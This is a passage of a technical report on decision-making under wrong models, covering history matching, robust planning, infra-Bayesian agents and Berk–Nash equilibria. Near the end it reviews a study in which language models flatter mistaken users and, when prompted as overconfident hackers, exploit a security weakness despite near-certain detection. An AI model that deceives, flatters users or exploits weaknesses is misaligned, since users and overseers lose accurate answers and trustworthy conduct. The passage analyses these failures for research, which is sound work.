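The reading has not ruled out any of the values kept, so they all have the same status. This changes the decision about frictionless bearings, which an engineer who trusted the best-fitting β would have turned down. With β anywhere between 0.387 and 0.696, the gain at an effort of 6 could be anything from nothing to about 1.2 units of work. An engineer who allowed for that range would conclude that the data do not settle the matter, and might borrow a set of bearings to try.

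History matching can also rule out every parameter value. If the engineer makes no allowance and adds a reading at an effort of 10, where the machine does 4.33 units of work, that reading alone requires β to be between 0.418 and 0.448, a range that does not overlap the earlier one. Least squares would still have produced an estimate, but with history matching the engineer learns that the equation is wrong or the allowance is too small.

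Analysts who also want a corrected prediction can estimate the discrepancy afterwards. In *Learning model discrepancy*, Gardner, Rogers and colleagues (2021) first use history matching to find plausible parameters, then fit a Gaussian process to the remaining error, averaging over those parameters. Because the Gaussian process comes second, it cannot make a bad parameter value look good. However, which values reach the second stage depends on how much error the first stage allows for.

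### Measuring part of the allowance on the simulator

A constant allowance would fail on the simple machine as effort increases. At an effort of 6, the prediction made with the true β is off by 0.9 units, so an allowance of 0.2 would rule out the true β. Goldstein and colleagues therefore let the allowance vary and divide it into two parts.

Internal discrepancy is the part that modellers can measure by experimenting on the simulator. In every simulator, some features are fixed for convenience, such as the starting conditions, the grid resolution or a rate that stays constant over time. The modellers hold the parameters at one setting, vary these features at random within limits they consider reasonable, and run the simulator for each variation. The average shift in the output gives a bias, and the spread gives a variance. They repeat this at other parameter settings and, if the results differ,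 fit an emulator to the bias and variance so that each setting gets its own allowance for error.

An engineer who suspected friction but did not want to estimate it could do the same by dividing the simulator's output by 1 + cx and trying values of c from 0 to 0.1. With β at 0.65, the outputs would spread over 0.06 units at an effort of 1, 0.74 at 4 and 3.25 at 10, so the allowance would grow with effort, as the real error does.

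External discrepancy is all the error that such experiments cannot reveal, including error from processes nobody has thought of. Modellers have to judge its size, and can do so partly by imagining a better simulator and considering how its results would differ, for instance whether the output would rise faster as a given input increases.

Goldstein and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on a simulator of predators and prey whose three parameters were rates of growth, death or interaction. Their "reality" was a more complicated, random version in which the rates drifted over time and the populations started at 1,910 prey and 710 predators, instead of the simulator's 2,000 and 800. A first round of history matching, with a deliberately cautious discrepancy allowance of 15 per cent of the output, kept 60 of 750 parameter settings. They then varied the starting populations, with a standard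 deviation of 40, and let the rates oscillate slightly. The starting populations accounted for most of the internal discrepancy at early times, while the oscillating rates sometimes mattered more later. Even after they added 2 per cent for external discrepancy, the total was well below 15 per cent.

These runs also showed how errors at different times are related. The researchers used the observed first peak in the populations to adjust the forecast of the second, which brought the forecasts closer to the true values and made them less uncertain.

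The test was an easy one, because the researchers had built the reality themselves and chose to vary two of the features they had changed in it. Modellers of a real ecosystem would have had to guess which features to vary. Even so, the true starting populations were 2.25 standard deviations from the simulator's.

### Planning for the worst environment in a set

An agent that acts on a simulator can make a similar allowance in its plans. The standard mathematical model of planning is the Markov decision process, in which each action in each state leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. A robust Markov decision process has a set of possible probabilities for each state and action, and the planner assumes the worst of them. For work on this approach, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case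 Robustness*, cite two papers of 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. For a task with an end, the value of a state s is

V(s) = max over a, min over P in U(s,a), of Σ P(s′) [ r(s,a,s′) + V(s′) ]

where a is the action, U(s,a) the set of possible probabilities, s′ the next state and r the reward.

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a wet floor or go round it. Arriving by the short route is worth 10, arriving by the long route is worth 8, and a fall is worth −50. If the robot falls with probability p, the short route has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 50p, or 10 − 60p. In the simulator p is 0.02, which makes the short route worth 8.8, so an agent that relied on this estimate would take it. A robust planner that allowed for any p up to 0.05 would value the short route at its worst case, 7, and go round. If p is in fact 0.02, going round lowers the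 expected value of each trip by 0.8.

The two routes are equally good when p is one in thirty, so the planner's choice depends on whether the set extends past that point. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) says that in most work on reinforcement learning of this kind, the set is a ball of some chosen kind centred on the simulator's probabilities, and the agent trains in that simulator. This requires a simulator close enough to reality that a ball of modest size contains the real probabilities.

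The rule can also be more cautious than the set requires, because it takes the worst case separately at every step. Low friction might be worst when the robot brakes and high friction worst when it slides a box, so the planner prepares for both on the same trip, even though the floor has only one coefficient of friction at a time.

### Training on many simulators at once

Roboticists more often use domain randomization, which changes the simulator at the start of each training episode. Bao and colleagues describe varying physical properties such as masses, joint friction, motor strength and delays, and adding disturbances such as random pushes and sensor noise. If the variations are broad enough to cover the real robot's behaviour, the policy should work on the robot without further training. The two-legged robot NimbRo-OP2X learned to withstand pushes this way.

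The usual rule is to choose the policy with the highest average reward over the randomized simulators. On the wet floor, this can lead to a different choice from robust planning even with the same allowance for error. If p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.05, its average is 0.025 and the short route is worth 8.5, so a policy trained for the average crosses the floor. This policy gives up less reward than the robust one when the simulator is right, but its reward is not guaranteed if the floor is at the slippery end of the range.

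Bao and colleagues call the choice of ranges heuristic. Ranges that are too narrow may not cover the real robot, while very broad ones can make the task too hard to learn or produce timid or unstable movement. In Yao and colleagues' rolling-ball test, randomizing made a policy worse. Bao and colleagues recommend calibrating the simulator first, because the remaining uncertainty about each parameter then suggests a narrower range. Engineers can also widen the ranges gradually during training, or give the policy a memory of recent observations and actions so that it can infer the current conditions and adjust its caution to them.

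Randomizing the parameters does not account for an effect that the equations leave out. Varying β in the simple machine's simulator produces only straight lines, but the real relationship is a curve. Random pushes may help because they can stand in for some missing forces, but whoever chooses them still has to guess how strong those forces are.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Robust planning and domain randomization usually start from a simulator and add a margin around it. Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory for agents that have no hypothesis close enough to the truth to add such a margin to. Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor set it out in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

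An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each of its hypotheses a probability and updates these as evidence comes in. Its predictions eventually become accurate if the true hypothesis had some probability at the start, however small. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives an example in which the true hypothesis starts with zero probability. An agent watches coin flips and assumes that they are independent, with a fixed but unknown bias. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). The actual sequence is 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After 31 flips, 21 of them heads, the agent gives heads a probability of two thirds, but the next 32 flips are all tails. The agent makes the same mistake at the end of every run, however much data it has.

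Gelb argues that agents in the real world are always in this position to some degree. The world contains the agent itself and other people and machines of similar complexity, so a complete description of the world would be too complex for the agent to compute.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is therefore a set of probability distributions, and the agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions in it. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, a household robot describes the movement of objects with ordinary probabilities but people's behaviour only with a set of distributions. The agent finds the lowest expected reward for each action across the set and takes the action for which this is highest.

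Gelb illustrates the rule with a bet. A powerful predictor called Omega picks one of two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer. The player can refuse to bet, or can answer and win $1.10 if right and lose $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his answer has no influence on the truth, expects to gain 5 cents on average and accepts. But Omega foresees what Bob would say to each question and asks one that he will get wrong, if there is one. Bob is right about both only a quarter of the time, so he actually loses 47.5 cents on average (0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475). Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, makes no assumption about how Omega chooses. Her worst case from betting is a loss, so she refuses. If Omega had chosen at random, her caution would have cost her 5 cents a round on average.

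An infra-Bayesian agent can still learn which of its hypotheses is true. Appel and Kosoy measure its progress by regret, the difference between what it earned and what it could have guaranteed itself by knowing the true hypothesis from the start:

R = T V* − (expected total reward over T rounds)

where V* is the best worst-case reward per round under the true hypothesis. They prove that an agent with low regret on all its hypotheses also does well when the world is not hostile. If several hypotheses are true of the world, it earns on average about as much as the most favourable of them guarantees, or more.

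The calculation can take a lot of computing. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) studied a simple case in which the agent repeatedly chooses an option and sees an outcome, and each hypothesis places linear constraints on the average outcome. They found an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and whose regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds cuts the average regret per round to about a tenth. They also proved that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so an efficient exact method for those is unlikely.

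### What caution gained and cost in a test

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and tested it on a slot machine with two arms. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to find out which was better. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of costing 1,000 on each pull. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents did, and their probability was correct in some tests and badly wrong in others. The table shows the results for agents that always chose the arm they currently valued most.

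| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent had an advantage only when the Bayesian agent wrongly thought traps were rare. When the Bayesian agent's expectations were right, the infra-Bayesian agent did no better in risky worlds, and in safe worlds its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. However, a wrong prior led to losses of hundreds of units, compared with about forty for needless caution.

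The experiment is weaker evidence about missing hypotheses than the theory's purpose might suggest, because both agents' models included the possibility of a trap and specified which arm would have it. The misled Bayesian agent differed only in the probability it gave to a trap. An infra-Bayesian agent whose set contained no world with a trap would also have pulled the better arm.

In another test, each arm's chance of paying could change from one pull to the next, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so even if the first arm had paid more for a long time, because under its hypothesis the odds could change at any moment. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, and it is correct against an adversary. But if the first arm's chance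 stayed at 0.7 and the second's at 0.4, the agent would earn an average of 0.3 less per pull than it could have, indefinitely. They note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

### Correcting an average with paired trials

People deciding whether to deploy a robot often want one number, its average success rate in reality. They can correct that number without correcting the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. They run many trials in simulation and a small number of paired trials, each with the same object and starting position in simulation and in reality. The estimate is

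average over the simulated trials + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 further trials, each run both in simulation and in reality, it succeeds 78 per cent of the time in simulation and 60 per cent in reality. The simulator overestimates success by 18 percentage points in these trials. Subtracting that from 80 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 62 per cent, which doesn't require knowing why the simulator is too optimistic.

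The 50 real trials alone give an estimate of 60 per cent, so the simulation is worth including only if it makes the result more precise. If the real and simulated scores both have variance σ² and their correlation across pairs is ρ, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). With n pairs and a very large number of simulated trials, the corrected estimate has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, while the real trials alone give σ²/n. The correction therefore improves precision only if ρ exceeds 0.5. With 50 pairs and 1,000 other simulated trials, the threshold rises slightly to 0.525, because the simulated average also has some error.

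Statisticians can lower this threshold by weighting the simulated scores. The best weight reduces the variance to σ²(1 − ρ²)/n, which is an improvement whenever the correlation is not zero. But they have to estimate the weight from the same few pairs. Badithela and colleagues tried a related method, control variates, and found that its confidence intervals could miss the true average more often than they should. SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of trials if the scores have known limits and the tested situations are a random sample of the ones that matter.

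The researchers tested SureSim on a robot arm that picks up and places objects. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a three-dimensional model of each from a single photograph. The extra simulated trials used up to about 2,100 other objects from an existing collection. The researchers evaluated two policies, one they had trained only to put a tomato on a plate and π₀, a general-purpose policy they had fine-tuned on seven objects. Each test used 60 pairs, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp.

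| Test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of the differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

To calculate the saving, they increased the number of real trials without simulation until the interval was as narrow as SureSim's. A saving of 25 per cent means that 60 real trials with simulation were as informative as 80 without it. For the tomato policy, the interval for the average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. Based on the variances alone, the expected saving would be nearly half. The guarantee for small samples probably accounts for much of the shortfall, because differences can take a wider range of values than the scores.

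In the easier positions, π₀ had an average real score of 0.98, so there were few failures for the simulator to predict and SureSim brought no benefit. Adding more simulated trials would not have helped, because the interval cannot become much narrower than the uncertainty in the correction, which comes from the 60 pairs. To raise the correlation, the researchers used the same random seed on both sides of each pair and averaged the simulated result over slightly different starting positions.

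The method assumes that the extra simulated objects are a sample from the same population as the real ones, which holds only loosely in the robot tests because the extra objects came from a different collection. In the test with four starting positions, π₀'s average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra ones. If that gap arose only because the extra objects were harder, the estimate for the real ones would be about 0.05 too low. Badithela and colleagues say no large collection of real objects with matching models exists yet. They also suggest replacing the physical simulator with a video world model, which would be easier to set up if its predictions were good enough.

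A corrected average gives little information about rare disasters. If a robot or software agent does serious damage once in a thousand trials, there is a 95 per cent chance that 50 pairs will include no such event. The correction for it would then be zero, and an interval 0.16 wide is far too broad to reveal a risk of 0.001.

### Where the size of the allowance comes from

The main objection to this view is that setting an allowance means making a claim about the error. On the simple machine, history matching at an effort of 4 keeps the true β only if the allowance has a standard deviation of at least 0.136. The engineer cannot learn this from the single reading, so the allowance, like a prior for the discrepancy, has to be based on other knowledge.

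Allowing for the error requires less knowledge than removing it, though. Goldstein and colleagues' first guess of 15 per cent of the output would have worked well on the simple machine, although they chose it for a different simulator. With β at 0.65, friction takes 17 per cent of the simulator's output at an effort of 4 and 33 per cent at 10. Three standard deviations of 15 per cent cover 45 per cent, so the true β would not be ruled out at any effort up to about 16, whereas the estimated correction had already failed at 10. But at an effort of 10 the rough allowance permits anything from 3.6 to 9.4 units of work, a range too wide to settle many decisions.

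An agent can also learn how large the allowance should be. In a simple version of Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm, the agent starts with a small set of outcomes that it considers possible. It acts on that set and enlarges it whenever the average of a block of observations falls outside it. This partly answers the objection, since the data now determine the size of the allowance. But the agent discovers that its set was too small only after something unexpected happens, and the guarantee on its regret weakens as the range of possible rewards grows. If the first unexpected event could be a deleted database, someone has to include that possibility in the set beforehand.

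A percentage is no use for an error of that kind, because a command either deletes the only copy or does not. Developers could still give a software agent a coarse rule, such as treating every command it cannot undo as possibly destructive and asking a person before running it. They would not have to foresee how the damage might happen. But the agent would ask about many harmless commands, and if people always refused, it would never learn which ones were harmless. The infra-Bayesian agent had the same difficulty in the safe worlds. Its median regret of 39.6 is the regret from pulling the worse arm 99 times, so it gathered almost no evidence that the better arm was safe.

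## The view that acting on a wrong model can hide its error

The infra-Bayesian agent that kept pulling the worse arm of its slot machine gathered almost no evidence about the better one. Economists have studied this problem more generally. A simulator's users can usually decide which data to collect, but an agent that acts on a model sees only the results of the actions it chose using that model. A wrong model can therefore lead an agent into situations where the model predicts well, and the agent then has no reason to doubt it.

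### An agent that chooses its effort

In this report's own example, an agent runs the simple machine, whose friction takes a growing share of the work as effort rises. The agent gains 1 from each unit of work and loses 0.05x² from an effort of x. It knows this loss but believes that the work is y = βx, so it expects a payoff of βx − 0.05x², which is largest at x = 10β.

The agent estimates β by dividing the work done by the effort. At an effort of x, that ratio is 0.65 / (1 + 0.05x). Suppose it starts with the true β of 0.65. It chooses an effort of 6.5, expects 4.23 units of work and gets 3.19, so it lowers β to 0.491 and its effort to 4.91. There the ratio is 0.522, and the effort goes back up to 5.22. If the agent keeps refitting β to its latest results, the changes shrink until the effort and the estimate reproduce each other:

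β = 0.65 / (1 + 0.5β)

The solution is β = 0.517, which gives an effort of 5.17. All the predictions in this table except those in the first row use that value.

| | Effort | Work predicted | Work done | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, with the true β | 6.50 | 4.23 | 3.19 | 1.076 |
| Where the agent settles | 5.17 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1.334 |
| True optimum | 4.38 | 2.26 | 2.33 | 1.376 |
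| A trial at low effort | 2.00 | 1.03 | 1.18 | 0.982 |

The agent's prediction is exactly right at the effort where it settles, 5.17, but that effort is too high because the agent has mistaken the average return on effort for the return on a little more effort. At 5.17, the machine does an average of 0.517 units of work per unit of effort, but a little more effort adds only 0.41 units of work per unit and costs 0.517. More readings at 5.17 would only confirm the agent's estimate. In a single trial at an effort of 2, the machine would do about 0.15 units more work than the agent predicts, which is three times the noise standard deviation of 0.05 used in earlier examples.

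### Best fit to self-made data

Economists call such a resting point a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define it for any number of players, but one agent is enough to show the idea. Let Q(y|x) be the true probability of outcome y after action x, Q_θ(y|x) the probability according to the agent's model with parameter θ, and p(x) the share of the time that the agent chooses x. The misfit of θ is

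K(p,θ) = Σ p(x) E[ ln( Q(y|x) / Q_θ(y|x) ) ]

where the sum runs over actions and E is the average over true outcomes. That average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With normal noise of known variance σ², it is the squared error in the predicted mean divided by 2σ². Because of the weights p(x), errors about actions the agent never takes count for nothing.

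The behaviour p is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if the agent could hold a belief about θ that meets two conditions:

- The belief gives weight only to values of θ that minimise K(p,θ).
- Every action the agent takes has the highest expected payoff under that belief.

An ordinary Nash equilibrium requires beliefs to be correct, while a Berk-Nash equilibrium requires only that they fit best. Berk was a statistician who proved in 1966 that a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false will come to believe whichever of them fit the data best. Esponda and Pouzo prove that a Berk-Nash equilibrium exists under mild conditions, and that if behaviour settles down, it settles at one.

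Their own examples include a taxpayer who makes the same mistake as the effort-choosing agent. She pays progressive taxes but believes every extra pound is taxed at her average rate. Her true marginal rate is higher, so she works more than is best for her.

Even the model that best fits the data may fit it poorly. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist that can charge 2 or 10 and sells an average of 34 units at 2 and 2 units at 10. It believes that sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5, which rules out the true line, 42 − 4 × price. If it always charged 2, its best-fitting line would predict revenue of 100 at the high price, compared with 68 at the low one, so it would switch. After a long spell at 10, where it earns only 20, every line that fits would predict revenue above 50 at the low price, so it would switch back. In the only equilibrium, it charges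 10 one time in 36.

The monopolist's error remains visible in its own sales records. In equilibrium its model predicts 6.7 sales at the high price, but it makes 2. It keeps using the model because the theory assumes that agents never question their family of models. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) stresses that only the outside analyst considers the possibility that the family is wrong, and proposes agents who take it into account. The paper also distinguishes Berk–Nash equilibrium from the stricter self-confirming equilibrium, in which beliefs must match the observed outcomes of every action taken. Only the effort-choosing agent meets the stricter condition, so only its error is fully hidden.

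### When learning makes things worse

Learning can even lead an agent away from a good choice. In an example in Esponda and Pouzo's *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), output is (ability + effort) × θ, where θ is the return on both, and the agent overrates its own ability and never revises that opinion. Suppose its ability is 1, it believes it is 2, the true θ is 1, and its payoff is output minus half the square of its effort. An agent that starts with the right θ chooses an effort of 1, which is the best choice. It expects an output of 3 and gets 2. Since it does not doubt its ability, it lowers its estimate of θ to two thirds and works less. Its effort eventually settles at about 0.618, where its predictions are exactly right but its payoff has fallen from 1.5 to 1.43. Esponda and Pouzo credit Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack with showing in 2018 how overconfidence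 makes learning self-defeating in this way.

### Actions that change the situation

Most AI systems act in sequences, so a wrong model affects which situations they meet as well as which actions they take. In *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2016), Esponda and Pouzo extend the definition to this case. Let σ(x|s) be the probability that the agent takes action x in state s, and m(s,x) the long-run share of the time it spends in state s taking action x. The misfit becomes

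K(m,θ) = Σ m(s,x) E[ ln( Q(s′|s,x) / Q_θ(s′|s,x) ) ]

where s′ is the next state. As before, the belief may include only values of θ that minimise the misfit, and the strategy must be the best one under that belief, now counting future payoffs. In addition, the shares m must reproduce themselves when the agent follows its strategy in the real environment:

m(s′,x′) = σ(x′|s′) Σ Q(s′|s,x) m(s,x)

One of their examples is a worker who believes that the chance of a job offer is constant, when in fact employers lay off more people in periods when offers are scarce. Suppose that good and bad periods are equally common. In good periods, she has a 2 per cent chance of losing her job and an unemployed person has a 60 per cent chance of an offer. In bad periods, the figures are 10 and 20 per cent. Someone who turns down a job then gets a new offer 40 per cent of the time, but someone who has just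 been laid off gets one only 27 per cent of the time. The worker sees offers only when she is out of work, which is sometimes because of a layoff, so she underestimates her chance of a new offer after turning down a job and accepts low wages. Accepting more jobs increases the share of her evidence that comes from layoffs.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the agent is impatient enough, the strategy and the shares of time can only settle at an equilibrium. For a more patient agent, the proof also requires that the agent expect to learn nothing more from any action. Ghosh (2025), in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, derives an upper limit on how much such an agent can lose by using the wrong model, and *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (2026) gives a way to approximate the equilibria by computer.

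### Behaviour that never settles

Some equilibria are much more likely to last than others. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) study equilibria in which the agent's action is the only best choice under every best-fitting belief. They prove that some starting beliefs make the probability of ending up at such an equilibrium as close to 1 as one likes.

In *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, Esponda and Pouzo (2025) define a larger set of actions for agents that may never settle on a single action. An action belongs to this set if it is the best choice under some belief that best fits data produced by actions in the set. They prove that the set contains every action an agent keeps returning to.

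Analysts can find the set by elimination. If the simple machine allows any effort from 1 to 10, the best-fitting β must lie between 0.433 and 0.619, so only efforts between 4.33 and 6.19 can be best choices. Repeating the step with data from only those efforts narrows the range to between 4.96 and 5.34, and then to between 5.13 and 5.21. Only 5.17 remains after every round, so the agent must end up there. For the monopolist, elimination rules out neither price.

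### Sycophancy, hallucination and deception as traps

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this theory to three failings of language models: sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), hallucination (stating falsehoods confidently) and strategic deception. They argue that all three can be rational responses to a wrong model of the world, which would explain why adjusting rewards in training often fails to remove them.

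In their account of sycophancy, an agent either agrees with a mistaken user or honestly corrects the mistake, and then receives approval or not. The true approval rates are p_S for agreeing and p_H for honesty. The agent's model has a single parameter. It assumes that agreeing wins approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a world in which users approve of both. If it agrees in a share q of its answers, the best-fitting value is

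θ* = q p_S + (1 − q)(1 − p_H)

and it prefers to agree whenever θ* is above 0.5.

Suppose that users approve of 60 per cent of agreeing answers and 90 per cent of honest ones. An agent that always agrees sees 60 per cent approval, infers that honesty would get 40 per cent, and continues to agree. Its prediction about its own answers is exactly right, as with the effort-choosing agent. An agent that starts out honest sees 90 per cent approval and stays honest. If both rates are below one half, each action makes the other look better and the agent alternates. The main theorem covers all the combinations:

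| True approval rates | Agent with the one-parameter model | Agent with a correct model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing above 0.5, honesty below | agrees | agrees |
| Honesty above 0.5, agreeing below | is honest | is honest |
| Both above 0.5 | can get stuck at either | takes the better one |
| Both below 0.5 | alternates | takes the better one |

This agent is certain to be honest only if users approve of honesty more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time, so rewarding honesty more than agreement is not enough. The same theorem applies to hallucination, with fluent falsehood in place of agreement and accuracy in place of honesty.

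The threshold of one half comes entirely from the assumption that the two approval rates add up to 1. Xu and colleagues call this a representative simplification, but an agent that estimated each rate separately would not have the threshold built into its model. The theorem describes what follows if a language model links its estimates for honesty and agreement in this way, which still has to be shown.

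The model of deception concerns risk. A deceptive action is worth V_S if it succeeds and V_F if the agent is caught, while honesty always pays V_H, which lies between them. Deception looks worthwhile to the agent if it thinks the chance of being caught is below

(V_S − V_H) / (V_S − V_F)

Xu and colleagues assume that the true chance is above this threshold, so honesty is better. They also assume that the agent can only believe values within a fixed range. They prove that deception is the only lasting behaviour if the whole range lies below the threshold, and that honesty is the only one if the whole range lies above it. If the range includes values on both sides, honesty is an equilibrium but deception remains rationalizable, because an honest agent never gathers evidence about the risk.

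The overconfident agent's error is plainly visible in its results, but the agent, like the monopolist, cannot use that evidence. If the true risk of being caught is 0.9 and the agent cannot believe in any risk above 0.1, it will be caught nine times out of ten and still carry on.

### What the experiments measured

Xu and colleagues tested both accounts on Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano, all from 2024 and 2025. The experiments included more than 30,000 trials and 1.5 million interactions. The models' weights did not change. Each prompt included the last ten actions and their rewards, and the researchers counted a model's use of this history as learning.

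In the sycophancy experiment, a simulated user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose between AGREE and CORRECT. The researchers prompted the model to maximise a user satisfaction score of 0 or 1. They tried 100 combinations of the two approval rates, running each one ten times for 50 steps, and scored the last fifth of each run.

The theorem's four regions appeared in all six families. The median rate of agreeing was near zero when only honesty was well rewarded, and the models almost always agreed when only agreement was. When both were well rewarded, results varied widely from run to run. When both were poorly rewarded, the models switched between honesty and agreement most often.

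A learner with no misspecified belief could produce the same pattern. Suppose it estimates a separate approval rate for each action, assumes a rate of one half for an action it has no evidence about, remembers only the last ten steps and always picks the action with the higher estimate. When both actions are approved often, it will usually stay with whichever it tried first, since 70 or 80 per cent approval beats an assumed 50. When both are approved rarely, it will drop each in turn, and an abandoned action will look worth trying again once the learner has forgotten its failures. This learner's model can represent the true approval rates, but the learner goes wrong because it forgets and does not explore. Xu and colleagues say that their results definitively rule out standard equilibrium models, but those models assume correct beliefs from the start, so the results do not rule out a learner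 with a correct model and too little data.

Asking the models how often they expect users to approve of honest answers would distinguish the two explanations. If users had approved of nine out of ten agreeing answers and the model had given no honest ones, the one-parameter agent must predict 10 per cent approval for honesty, while the forgetful learner would still predict about 50 per cent. The experiment recorded only choices, which were consistent with a misspecified belief but don't establish that the models had one.

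The deception experiment used a security game in which reporting a weakness earned a reward of 10, while exploiting it earned 100, or −100 if the model was caught. Exploiting therefore has the higher expected reward only when the risk of being caught is below 0.45. The researchers varied the true risk from 0 to 1 and gave the models one of three prompts. "Overconfident" models exploited the weakness almost every time, even when they were certain to be caught, and "pessimistic" models almost never did, even when there was no risk. "Conflicted" models fell in between and exploited less as the risk rose, though many continued to some extent above 0.45.

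Here the prompts supplied the beliefs. The overconfident model was told to act as a hacker who puts the risk below 10 per cent, with the instruction "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The pessimistic model was told to treat safety as its highest priority and put the risk above 90 per cent. The conflicted model was told to use the observed frequency, limited to between 0.10 and 0.60. The results show that the models follow such instructions against strong evidence, which matters for any system whose operators write its prompt. They do not show that training gives models beliefs of this kind. The prompts also changed the models' roles and priorities, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the belief. The theory allows both actions for the conflicted models, so intermediate rates could hardly have contradicted it.

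### Restricting what a system can believe

Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should shape the beliefs an agent can hold as well as its rewards, an approach they call Subjective Model Engineering. They suggest adding a separate risk-assessing module that cannot output a probability of failure below a set minimum, including more examples of failure and caution in the training data, and removing any circuits that encode a low risk of detection. They tested prompts but none of these measures.

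The main advantage of a floor is that it works without any evidence from the environment, but the right floor depends on the stakes. In the security game, any floor above 0.45 prevents exploitation. If the prize rises from 100 to 1,000, the threshold rises to 0.9, so an agent with a floor of 0.5 will exploit the weakness. Developers would need to know the largest prize the agent could ever encounter, or set the floor so high that the agent rejects almost every risk.

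Restricting an agent's beliefs also makes its model wrong on purpose. This does no harm in the security game, since nobody wants the agent to cheat even when it would get away with it. But when a restriction discourages useful actions, it can create the kind of trap the theory describes. A software agent that must believe every unfamiliar command has at least a 50 per cent chance of destroying data will avoid harmless commands indefinitely, so it will never gather evidence that the belief is wrong. Restrictions can also fail to exclude errors that their designers haven't thought of. The effort-choosing agent, for example, could not have learned about friction from any limit on the possible values of β.

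### Trying something else on purpose

The agent could instead take some actions to learn from the results. This works best when its family of models includes the truth and it lacks only evidence. For example, if the agent on the simple machine wrongly believed that β was zero, it would make no effort, see no work done and never discover its mistake. A single trial with some effort would be enough to correct the belief. Esponda and Pouzo define a refinement, perfect Berk–Nash equilibrium, that excludes equilibria of this sort because they would not persist if the agent occasionally experimented.

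Occasional trials at low effort barely move the equilibrium from 5.17. Suppose the agent spends one period in ten at an effort of 2 and fits y = βx to all its results. High-effort readings dominate the fit, so β rises only from 0.517 to 0.518. The agent's usual effort then rises to 5.18, slightly further from the optimum of 4.38. The low-effort trial reveals the error only if someone treats the 0.15 units that the fit leaves unexplained as evidence against a straight line through the origin.

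A small change to the model would correct the choice. Esponda and Pouzo show that their taxpayer chooses the right amount of work if she fits a straight line that need not pass through zero, although she still wrongly believes her marginal rate is constant. On the simple machine, an agent that varied its effort slightly and fitted y = a + bx would learn the slope of the real curve near its current effort and settle at 4.38. Its model would predict 0.42 units of work for zero effort, but that error would not affect its choice.

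Experiments sometimes correct an agent's behaviour even if its model stays wrong. With approval rates of 60 per cent for agreement and 90 per cent for honesty, the sycophantic agent's θ* falls below 0.5 once it gives honest answers more than a fifth of the time. If it gives them only a tenth of the time, θ* stays above 0.5 and the agent remains sycophantic.

Trials on the simple machine reduce the payoff only slightly. At an effort of 2, the agent's payoff is 0.35 below its usual level. If the agent learns the right lesson from the trial, it can move to the true optimum, which gains 0.042 per period and makes up the loss after nine periods. A trial at an effort of 4 would expose a smaller gap, 0.10 units, but would happen to raise the payoff.

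The calculation changes when a trial can do lasting damage. Suppose an agent avoids a command that would save it 1 unit of work on each of 500 future occasions if harmless, but would cause a loss of 100,000 units if destructive. Trying the command is worthwhile only if the chance that it is destructive is below about 0.5 per cent, and an agent that already knew the chance was that low would have little need for the trial. Rare failures are even harder to test for. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a thousand uses, the agent would need about 3,000 trials, each carrying the full risk of damage.

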